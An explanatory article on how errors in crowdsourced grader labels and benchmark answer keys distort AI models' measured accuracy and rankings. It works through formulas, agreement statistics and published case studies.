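# Handling noisy crowdsourced labels when grading AI model outputs

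## How human labels become a score for an AI system

Evaluators score an AI system by comparing its output with human judgements of what is correct. These judgements, or labels, are called noisy because they contain mistakes. The problem is most familiar from crowdsourcing, where an evaluator posts small paid tasks on a platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk and many strangers each do a few. Crowdsourcing made it possible to collect more labels than any research group could produce by itself. ImageNet, an image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, holds about 14 million labels from some 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024).

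Evaluating AI systems is now one of the main reasons researchers use crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text responses from a crowd, 58 had done so to evaluate the output of AI models, the most common purpose.

### Three uses of human labels

Sometimes people write the questions and fix the correct answers before the AI system has produced anything, and the same answer key then serves for every model. Reusing the key saves work, but it also spreads the key's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses a statistical method from educational testing to look for wrong answers in keys, describes keys that benchmark makers freeze at release and others copy, along with their errors, into later benchmarks.

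Even with a correct answer key, a score can be wrong if the model's answer is compared with the key incorrectly. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review cases that six physics benchmarks had counted as model failures. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth ball on top, where each ball has weight P. The key gave (√6/18)P and the model gave P/(3√6). These are equal, but the program that compared them awarded zero.

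An answer key works only when the correct answer is short and settled. For a summary or a page of advice, people have to read the output and mark it right or wrong, or mark it for particular faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it contained a factual error or refused a reasonable request, and had a separate group rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Labels from direct grading apply only to the answers that people read, so when a new version of the model writes new answers, people have to grade those too.

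In many evaluations, people only choose the better of two answers. The resulting score is a win rate rather than an accuracy, since the winning answer may still be wrong. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) is a large collection of such choices between long answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI models that judge answers, people who compared Hindi answers for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. The longer answers may have been more relevant, or their length may have impressed people, and the choices alone don't show which.

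### From labels to an accuracy

An item is one unit to score, such as a question or a single AI answer. A grader is a person who labels items, whether a crowd worker or an expert, and a label is one grader's judgement of one item. When several graders label the same item, the evaluator has to turn their labels into one verdict, called the reference label, which the evaluation treats as the truth.

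With direct grading the arithmetic is short. Write 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For each of N answers, let t stand for the truth and r for the reference label. Then:

- true accuracy = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N
- measured accuracy = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N
- label error rate = the share of answers for which r and t differ

An evaluator can compute only the measured accuracy. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that if the truth were available for every item, nobody would need the labels. In practice, evaluators use a stand-in for the truth, often expert labels on a subset of the items, and the experts can be wrong too.

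### Where bad labels come from

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into parts due to the item, the grader and the moment. It illustrates the last of these with the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. A grader who knows this is true marks it false on one occasion because they are tired or distracted, but would probably get it right if asked again.

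Carelessness is a more basic problem, because a careless grader never really looks at the item. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. A few comments were ambiguous unless the grader clicked to open the surrounding thread. Hartmann used those comments to identify inattentive graders, and excluded anyone who scored below chance on them from a comparison with AI models.

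Other graders hand the job to a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors hired to help improve OpenAI's models had lost their work for doing this. The best evidence of how common it is comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions to studies of all kinds. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the format that grading uses. The true rate could be lower than 1%, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, or higher, because the researchers could not see their use of other AI services.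 In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 experienced researchers had noticed AI-written responses in their own data. That is compatible with a rate of 1%, because a researcher needs only one such response in a dataset to have seen one.

Chatbot labels can be accurate. The best model in Hartmann's study labelled 94.5% of the comments correctly, and only one of the 73 people did better. But workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to copy the same mistakes, and the evaluator doesn't get the human judgement they paid for.

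Some graders try but cannot tell whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were right, and the study paid a bonus for each correct verdict. Graders who saw only the question and the answer judged 53.8% of the cases correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The problems were too hard for them, and the bonus makes lack of effort an unlikely explanation.

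A bias that many graders share is more troublesome. Hosking and colleagues had language models write some answers in a confident tone and others in a hesitant one, then compared the crowd's labels with their own careful labels on a subset. The crowd often missed factual errors, especially in confident answers. The crowd also reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers concede that their own labels are not neutral, but a difference in strictness would not easily explain why the two sets of labels differed in opposite directions.

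Palod and colleagues also report that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI answer, and conclude that this happens whether or not the answer is correct. Their published rates imply that an explanation in favour of the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from about 53% to 58%. With 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could easily be chance, so the data only partly support their conclusion.

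Some errors start with the item. Take another of the claims that Chew and colleagues use as illustrations, "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression." Is it false, or is it unverifiable, given that nobody has named the study? A competent grader could defend either label, but the reference label has to be one of them. In data where four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, Chew and colleagues found the odds of a wrong label about nine times as high for ambiguous items. They identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of labels itself, so part of that link is built in. Even so, error rates varied a good deal more from item to item than from grader to grader. (Some disagreements are not errors at all, a distinction that *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) draws between invalid labels and different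 but equally valid ones.)

A defective item has no right answer. For example, a physics question might give the temperature at one end of a metal rod and ask for the temperature in the middle an hour later, but leave out what happens at the other end. Any single number in the answer key is then a guess about what the question's writer had in mind. Ansari and colleagues found omissions of this kind, including missing boundary conditions. On the three benchmarks that drew on existing exercises and exams, their physicists blamed the benchmark or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in four. They had picked questions that one leading model had failed on every attempt, and such faults are concentrated among those questions, so the ratio is weak evidence about the benchmarks as a whole.

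Answer keys can also become outdated. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an AI model's audit of 612 medical questions, followed by a second review with instructions to defend the published key. The second reviewer upheld 125 objections. The categories included outdated keys, which were presumably correct when written, as well as wrong keys, ambiguous questions and questions with an equally defensible alternative answer.

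### Random errors and shared errors

For an evaluator dealing with bad labels, whether graders err together matters more than how often they err. Suppose five graders each get one label in five wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about the same answer with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,000 answers. If instead they all make the same mistakes, for instance because a confident tone misleads them, all five will be wrong on one answer in five, even though each grader is just as accurate as before. Real crowds fall somewhere between these two cases.

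More labels therefore help correct random errors, because four graders who did not slip can outvote one who did. Extra labels do almost nothing about a shared error, because a sixth grader from the same crowd will probably be misled by the same tone, leaving the evaluator with more agreement on the wrong label. It helps instead to change who does the grading or what they see. Palod and colleagues changed what graders saw by showing them arguments both for and against the AI's answer. By the same back-calculation, acceptance of wrong answers fell to about 47% while acceptance of right answers rose to 68%. The groups were small, but both changes were improvements, which we would not expect from adding graders who saw only the answers.

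Harvey and colleagues sort remedies by the source of the problem: retrain or remove graders who do not follow the instructions, rewrite instructions that leave the label open, and repair or discard items that do not contain enough information. They also describe some managers who misdiagnosed widespread disagreement that probably came from unclear tasks. These managers rejected the work of large numbers of graders and refused to pay them, but left the tasks as unclear as before.

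It can be hard to tell a shared error from a faulty key, because in both cases many graders give the same answer and the key has a different one. Hartmann told graders to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but also gave them a rule under which statements about all members of a group count as generic. Many graders followed the rule and chose "generic", which was wrong according to the key. Hartmann decided that the instructions were inconsistent and revised the categories for future work.

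### Two chatbots and five crowd workers

In an invented example, two chatbots, A and B, each give 1,000 answers. A is right on 900 and B on 850, so their true accuracies are 90% and 85%. Five crowd workers each mark all 2,000 answers right or wrong. Each worker has an 80% chance of marking an answer correctly, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the basic version of the example, the workers' mistakes are independent of each other.

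The assumed accuracy of 80% describes a fairly good crowd worker on a task within that worker's ability. Hartmann's crowd workers were correct on about 69% of items and a group of seven linguistics students on 80.8%, though with three options instead of two. In the study by Palod and colleagues, graders of exam problems were correct on 53.8%. The other assumptions are generous too. Graders usually label only some of the items, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, because paying everyone to label everything costs too much.

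The evaluator receives a table with 2,000 rows and five columns, 10,000 marks in all. The table shows which worker gave each mark, how often any two workers agree, and what share of each chatbot's answers each worker marked right. About 2,000 of the marks are wrong, but the table does not show which ones. The evaluator does not know the chatbots' true accuracies of 90% and 85%, and the measured accuracies may differ from them. The evaluator also does not know that the workers are 80% accurate, because measuring this would require knowing whether at least some of the answers are actually right.

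The table also can't be used to tell whether workers make mistakes independently. Suppose four workers marked an answer right and one marked it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the fifth worker most likely made an error. But if the answer was wrong and confidently worded, it may have misled the other four, and the fifth may be the only one who checked.

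## How wrong labels change a measured accuracy

The simplest way to turn the evaluator's table into a score is to use one worker's marks and ignore the other four columns. Chatbot A gave 900 right answers, and a worker who is correct 80% of the time will mark about 720 of them as right. The same worker will also mark about 20 of A's 100 wrong answers as right. That makes about 740 out of 1,000, a measured accuracy of 74% against a true accuracy of 90%. For chatbot B, the total is about 680 plus 30, or 710, which gives 71% against a true 85%. The worker's errors lower both scores substantially and shrink the gap between the chatbots from five points to three.

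### What graders' mistakes do to a score and a gap

Some graders are better at recognising right answers than at catching wrong ones, so the general formula needs two numbers for the grader. Let a be the true accuracy, s the chance that the grader marks a right answer right, and t the chance that the grader marks a wrong answer wrong. Right answers are a share a of the total, and a fraction s of them earn a mark. Wrong answers are the remaining 1 − a, and a fraction 1 − t of them earn a mark they don't deserve. So:

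measured accuracy = a·s + (1 − a)·(1 − t)

which rearranges to

measured accuracy = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)·a

This is a straight line in a, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out how wrong labels affect comparisons between models. If s and t are the same for both models, the term 1 − t cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving the true gap multiplied by s + t − 1. For the workers in the example, that factor is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so a true gap of five points is measured as three.

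When s + t = 1, the factor is zero and every model gets the same score. This happens when a grader tosses a coin or marks every answer right. Real graders can come close. In the study by Palod and colleagues, graders of entrance-exam problems accepted about 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones, which gives a factor of 0.08. Such graders would shrink a five-point gap between two models to less than half a point.

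Label errors can leave two chatbots' measured accuracies close to the truth and still distort the gap between them. Lenient graders with s = 0.95 and t = 0.6 would give chatbot A 89.5% and chatbot B 86.75%. Both scores are close to the true values of 90% and 85% because the wrong answers the graders accept roughly offset the right answers they reject. However, the measured gap is only 2.75 points instead of five.

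A smaller gap is also harder to tell from chance. If each chatbot's 1,000 answers are a random sample of what it would write, the five-point gap with perfect labels is about 3.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). With one worker's marks, the three-point gap is only 1.5 times its standard error, which a careful evaluator would treat as a tie. Getting back to 3.4 standard errors would take about five times as many answers.

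Collot and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose graders, human or automatic, by the average of s and t rather than by overall accuracy. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 answers broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless answers, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. Because nearly all the answers were harmless, the second judge had the higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, but it preserved only 49% of a true difference between models, while the first preserved 61%. However, the first judge also raised about twice as many false alarms, which add noise. By the same standard-error calculation, the two judges would need about the same number of answers to detect a given difference.

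These calculations assume that s and t are the same for both models, which is doubtful if workers respond to style. Suppose chatbot B writes more confidently, and the workers catch only half of its wrong answers instead of 80%. B's score becomes 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 75.5%, which puts it ahead of A at 74%. Hosking and colleagues found that crowds miss factual errors in confident answers, a bias that would have this effect.

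### How far a faulty answer key can mislead

When evaluators grade models against an answer key, any wrong labels are the same for every model. Evaluators rarely know which labels are wrong, but an audit may give them an estimate of the label error rate, e. A model's measured accuracy can differ from its true accuracy by at most e.

If a share e of the items have a wrong key, a single model's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by at most e. An item with a correct key counts the same way in both accuracies, because the model's answer matches the key exactly when it is right. Only items with a wrong key can count differently, and the difference reaches e if they all change the accuracy in the same direction.

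For two models scored with the same key, write m₁ and m₂ for the measured accuracies and a₁ and a₂ for the true ones. Then

(m₁ − m₂) − (a₁ − a₂) = (m₁ − a₁) − (m₂ − a₂)

Each bracket on the right lies between −e and e, so the measured gap is within 2e of the true gap. A measured lead of more than 2e must therefore have the right sign, but a smaller lead may have the wrong one.

Wrong labels can shift the gap between two models' scores by the full limit of 2e. Suppose the key is wrong on five of 100 questions, so e is 5%. Model X gives the key's wrong answer on all five, and model Y gives the true answer on all five. On the other 95 questions, X is right 80 times and Y 76 times. X therefore scores 85% and Y 76%, a lead of nine points for X. But X actually answered 80 questions correctly and Y 81, so the wrong labels shifted the gap by ten points, or 2e.

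Few published comparisons would pass this test. Errors in 3% of a key's labels could in principle reverse any lead under six points. For BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the development set is faulty. That makes 2e 74 points, so the errors could in principle reverse almost any lead. A statistical analysis in the same paper is less pessimistic but still finds that the set can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20.

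The BIRD leaderboard officially uses a separate hidden test set, but *SALUS* gives some evidence that its labels may have the same faults as those in the development set. Systems that are nearly tied on the development set appear in the same order on the hidden set far more often than chance would predict, as they would if both sets had the same faults. This evidence is weak because small but real differences in ability would produce the same pattern.

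In practice, 2e is often far too pessimistic. When two models give the same answer to an item with a wrong key, the error changes both scores equally and leaves the gap between them the same. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models understand how fast a program runs, compares random errors in a shared key with errors drawn separately for each model. Treating the errors as separate overstated the standard deviation of the gap by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. A label error rate of 16% therefore does not make a lead of a few points meaningless. However, the comparison covers only random errors, which are the easier case.

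### When errors preserve the order of models

A wrong key lowers a model's score when the model gives the right answer, and raises it when the model makes the same mistake as the key. If the model makes some other mistake, the item counts as a failure either way. So:

measured accuracy = a − (share of items where the model is right and the key is wrong) + (share where the model repeats the key's mistake)

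Now suppose that the key's errors fall on items at random, whatever the models do. A model with true accuracy a loses a share e·a of the items. It gains only where its own wrong answer happens to coincide with the key's, and if that happens with probability c, then

measured accuracy = a·(1 − e) + (1 − a)·e·c

As with direct grading, this is a line that slopes upwards as long as fewer than half the keys are wrong, so the more accurate model gets the higher expected score. With four answer options, random mistakes and e = 10%, c is one third, and true accuracies of 90% and 85% become 81.3% and 77.0%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.3, but the models stay in the same order.

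The argument fails when c differs between models. This can happen because many test sets come from the same source as the models' training data. If the people who labelled that source made systematic mistakes, a model can learn those mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made this problem widely known in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had crowd workers check the flagged items. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of sketches. For ImageNet they found about 6%. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels the algorithm hadn't flagged. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, puts the ImageNet figure at 11.1%, based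 on a newer relabelling of all 50,000 validation images.

When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels of two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the model rankings did not change, although later papers often cite their work as showing that label errors reorder models. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did and gave the correct answer less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that a 6% increase in the prevalence of such images in ImageNet would be enough for ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50.

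Newer evidence comes closer to an actual reversal. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The errors follow patterns that a model can learn. Of the pages the reviewers moved out of the letter category, 84% were memos. Several hundred pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 with a different label.

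The test set has 1,166 pages for which the reviewers could assign a better category. The LayoutLMv3 model gave the old, wrong label for 75.8% of these pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies gave the old label for 56.8%. Correcting the test labels and dropping pages that had no clear category raised the scores of most models but slightly lowered those of LayoutLMv3 and Donut, the two most accurate models.

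Correcting the test labels erased LayoutLMv3's 1.7-point lead over a simple classifier that used word frequencies and image features. LayoutLMv3 had scored 94.8% to the classifier's 93.1% on the original test set. On the corrected set it scored 94.6% to the classifier's 94.8%, a difference too small to show that the simpler classifier was better. When Larson and Leach retrained both on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, by 97.5% to 97.1%. So it had lost its lead because it had learned the wrong labels well, not because it was a poor model.

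Sometimes wrong labels barely change a model's measured accuracy because the correct answers they mark wrong nearly balance the wrong answers they mark correct. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that an earlier AI model could not classify. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on the part that comes from ImageNet, accepting only objects that human annotators had found in the picture. The model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, although 26% of the answers originally marked wrong were now counted as correct and 13% of those originally marked correct were now counted as wrong. The first change added about nine points to its accuracy, and the second removed about eight. The ranking changed little, with no model in the top ten moving more than two places.

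Guo also tried a more lenient correction, which added the newly found objects to the accepted answers but kept the old labels. This raised the best model's score by eight points. An evaluator who only looks for correct answers that were marked wrong will overstate models' accuracy, because answers that match wrong labels still count as correct.

### Why errors matter most near the top

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the answer key's errors remain, so those errors cause a larger share of the models' apparent failures. If 5% of the key's labels are wrong at random and a model never repeats those errors, they cause 7% of its apparent failures at a true accuracy of 60%, 31% at 90%, and 71% at 98%. Leads between top models also tend to be small, so they are more likely to fall below 2e.

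This concentration can be strong. In Guo's data, all 66 image classifiers tested got the same 1,892 ImageNet images wrong. Of those on which the human annotators had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Benchmark builders often collect such images to make a harder test. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet itself, based on images on which two AI models agree. Careful selection may prevent this. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a model got wrong, but people then kept only the clear ones. When one annotator checked it blind for Guo's study, 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

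The fullest account of label errors when accuracy is near the top of the scale comes from word-sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. For instance, "study" in "the study focuses on a microbe" could mean an activity or a written report. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored each system's answers to the same 4,861 items with three successive answer keys. Because the answers stayed the same, any change in a system's score comes from the keys.

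| System | Original key | 2022 revision | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC were built specifically for this task, and the other three are general language models. SANDWiCH ranked first with the original key, but with the newest one it is about ten points behind the language models. Its score has fallen with each correction to the key, as you would expect if it had learned some of the original annotators' mistakes.

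Philippov and colleagues argue that label errors begin to determine the ranking once systems pass 90%, because the answer key then contains about as many errors as the systems make. For years the best systems had scored between 79% and 83%, and a few percent of wrong labels made little difference. Their counts of individual items support this. The final revision turned 190 of GPT-5.5's failures into successes and only five successes into failures. GPT-5.5 had failed about 400 items under the 2022 key, so nearly half of its apparent failures were due to errors in the key. ConSeC had failed nearly twice as many, and the revision turned 113 of those into successes and 79 successes into failures. The 90% threshold has to refer to true accuracy, though, because no system scored above 87% with the original key. An evaluator using that key would have had no sign that the models had passed the threshold.

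The score changes from the last revision should be treated with some caution. Three professional lexicographers made the corrections, but they reviewed only 363 items, each disputed by at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score could therefore rise a lot but hardly fall, and any mistakes it shares with the old key remain in the new one. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were selected, still gained 3.3 points. That makes a bias towards one company's model less likely, but the revision could still favour language models in general.

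The change of leader doesn't depend on the disputed step. It had already happened with the 2022 revision, for which a linguist reviewed the labels long before these language models existed. (That revision has been public since then, so the models may have seen it in training.)

A key can reliably rank the three language models only if twice its error rate, 2e, is smaller than the gaps between their scores. GPT-5.5, in first place, leads Gemini 3.1 Pro, in third, by 0.7 points. Among the items that no lexicographer reviewed, language models from five other families all agreed with each other and disagreed with the key on 16, or 0.35%. If those 16 labels are wrong, 2e is already about 0.7 points. Philippov and colleagues treat the three models as tied for a separate reason, which is that the differences between them could be due to chance.

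### Is 100% minus the error rate a ceiling?

A model that answers every item correctly scores 100% minus the key's error rate e, because it is marked wrong on exactly the items where the key is wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, it scores 95%. An imperfect model can score higher than this by repeating the key's errors, and one that reproduces the whole key scores 100%. The label error rate therefore doesn't set an upper limit on every model's score, although people often read it that way.

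This happens in practice on RVL-CDIP, where about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A perfect model would score around 90%, yet the best published result is 98.8%, which means the model disagreed with the label on only 480 of the 40,000 test pages. On 3,677 of those 40,000 pages, the label is plainly wrong or no category fits. The model must therefore have repeated the faulty label on at least 3,197 of them, or 87%, and its true accuracy can't be above about 92%. Larson and Leach also conclude that such a score measures how closely a model matches the original labelling.

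A score above 100% minus e is therefore a warning sign. A model that scores below that figure may still have learned some of the key's mistakes, but the score helps show how much of the remaining error could come from wrong labels. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar V, 2026) uses the figure this way. The task is to decide, at each pause in a Tamil telephone call, whether the speaker has finished, so that a voice agent can reply at the right time. An AI model supplied the labels, and their accuracy was estimated from a human listener's judgements of 197 clips. The estimate was 99.3% for the 62.3% of test clips where two sources of evidence about the label agreed and 93.5% for the disputed remainder, which gives a weighted average of 97.1%.

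The best model in the study scored 86.13%. With e at 2.9%, its true accuracy must lie between about 83% and 89%, so the model's own mistakes account for at least 11 of the 14 points it lost. (Later methods narrow this range by inverting the formula for measured accuracy.) The model also scored almost 16 points higher than an existing detector that had no Tamil training, well beyond the 5.8 points that wrong labels could account for. Wrong labels could, however, explain its 2.4-point lead over a smaller version of itself.

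These limits are only as accurate as the estimate of e, which here comes from one person who heard each short clip once, without the rest of the call. Three of that person's judgements turned out to be wrong on a second listen. Santhoshkumar V therefore calls the 97.1% an estimate rather than a hard ceiling.

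## What agreement and disagreement between graders show

High agreement between graders is weaker evidence of accurate labels than it looks, and low agreement doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake. Evaluators can measure agreement without knowing the correct labels, and researchers often report it as evidence that their labels are good.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same label. It can be high even when the graders don't judge anything. Suppose two graders each mark 95% of a chatbot's answers right, and they agree on 92% of the answers. If both had ignored the answers and marked a random 95% of them right, they would still have agreed on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%.

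Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two graders got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these graders, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both graders had marked half the answers as right instead of 95%, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

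The figure is low because the graders rarely reject the same answers. Out of 100 answers, both accept 91, both reject one, and each rejects four that the other accepts. They agree on only one of the nine answers that at least one of them rejects, so an evaluator learns very little from their grades about which answers are wrong.

Most of the labels could still be correct. Suppose 95% of the answers are right, and each grader, working independently, accepts 97% of the right answers and rejects 43% of the wrong ones. These graders would produce the figures above, and 94% of their labels would be correct. They would still be poor at comparing chatbots, because the gap they measured would be only 0.97 + 0.43 − 1 = 0.40 of the true gap.

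The five crowd workers in the running example are correct 80% of the time. The kappa between any two of them is 0.17 on chatbot A's answers and 0.22 on chatbot B's, more of which are wrong. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the graders, so requiring a fixed minimum kappa can mean rejecting good graders on one set of items and accepting worse ones on another.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the 95% example, it also comes to about 0.16. Its advantage is that it works with any number of graders, even if some of them skipped items, and on a five-point scale it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

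Fleiss' kappa extends the kappa formula to more than two graders. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three AI models classify grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement). The models agreed 80% of the time, against 65% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of about 0.43, which is moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb.

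### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, an evaluator can work out how accurate graders are from agreement alone. Take two independent graders who are each correct 80% of the time on right-or-wrong items. They agree when both are correct or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The calculation also runs backwards. If A is the agreement rate and p is each grader's accuracy, then

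A = p² + (1 − p)², so p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 68% gives p = 80%. (Two graders who are correct only 20% of the time would also agree 68% of the time, so the evaluator has to assume that they do better than guessing.)

With three graders, the evaluator can work out each grader's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers, even if the accuracies differ. For any pair with accuracies p and q, the agreement rate A satisfies 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the graders' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

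Estimating accuracy from agreement fails when graders share a bias. Suppose that a fifth of the answers have a confident tone that misleads both graders every time, and that they grade the rest as before. Each grader's accuracy falls from 80% to 0.8 × 80% = 64%. But they now agree on every misleading answer, so their agreement rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.68 = 74.4%, and the formula's estimate of their accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. Items that are hard for everyone have a similar effect, because the graders' mistakes fall on the same items.

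AI graders may also agree with each other because they share biases. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that, on teaching-related tasks, AI models' behaviour correlated more closely with other models' behaviour than with human experts', and that the models' shared biases matched teaching quality poorly.

If an item has two possible labels and only one is correct, then whenever two graders disagree, one of them is wrong. Two graders who agree on 92% of items therefore can't have an average accuracy above 96%, whether or not they tend to make the same mistakes. Their accuracy could be much lower, because they may both be wrong on items where they agree.

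### When a model agrees with experts better than experts do

Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of mathematics lessons from about 300 American classrooms. The 63 human graders were far better prepared than a crowd. They had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. Even so, the rank correlation between two graders of the same lesson ranged from only 0.19 to 0.47 across 13 aspects of teaching. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they put the lessons in the same order, and 0 that their orders were unrelated.)

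Hardy trained several small language models to predict the ratings from lesson transcripts. On all 13 aspects, the models' ratings correlated better with a randomly chosen human grader's than a second human's did, which by the usual standards means the models had surpassed the experts. For the quality of the teacher's explanations, the correlations were 0.46 for the models and 0.27 for the humans.

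This is easier than it sounds, because a second human brings their own random errors to the comparison, while a model trained on many people's ratings averages such errors out. If two graders correlate at 0.27 and their errors are purely random, a grader who made no errors would correlate with each of them at √0.27, or about 0.52. A good model might therefore score 0.46, but so might a model that relies on something else in the transcript that tends to accompany high ratings.

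To tell these apart, Hardy estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between teachers, rather than from the particular lesson or grader. For explanations, where the standard measure had ranked the models above the experts, the share was 15% for the human ratings and zero for the models' ratings. Hardy concludes that the models had probably found speech patterns that go with high scores but have little to do with how well a teacher explains.

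The human labels also look unreliable. Across all the aspects, only about 11% of the variation in them reflected lasting differences between teachers. Some of the rest may reflect real changes in teaching, since a teacher can explain fractions well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. But if a school judged a teacher on one such rating, the result would depend mostly on things other than how well that teacher usually teaches.

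Hardy also tested GPT models from a 2023 study, which had rated lessons from instructions, without training on human ratings. Their ratings correlated with the human graders' at between 0.04 and 0.12 on the four aspects they rated. After Hardy adjusted for estimated teaching quality, the models rated Black teachers more harshly than White teachers. Hardy also calculated that adding their ratings to a human's would make the result less reliable. The trained models showed a bias against Black teachers too, on the aspect where human graders agreed least. Results for models from 2023 are weak evidence about current ones. Hardy's method is still useful, but it estimates a lesson's true quality from the ratings, so it would not detect a prejudice that all the graders shared.

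To judge whether labels are good enough, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the grading. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue in *Beyond Agreement* that education researchers rely too heavily on agreement between graders for this judgment. They would also check whether the labels help to improve learning, which agreement cannot show.

### Does every item have one right label?

All the calculations so far assume that each item has a single correct label. If it does, disagreement is error, and evaluators should remove it with clearer instructions and more expert graders.

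Some of the best evidence for this view comes from HealthBench, a large test of AI models' medical answers in which doctors judge whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 of these cases, most of them judged by two doctors, and found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5%. For some of the questions, a separate group of doctors had recorded whether information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and whether the medicine itself was unsettled. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was incomplete or ambiguous, 13.4% where only the medicine was unsettled, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. So the extra disagreement came from faults that a better-written question could fix.

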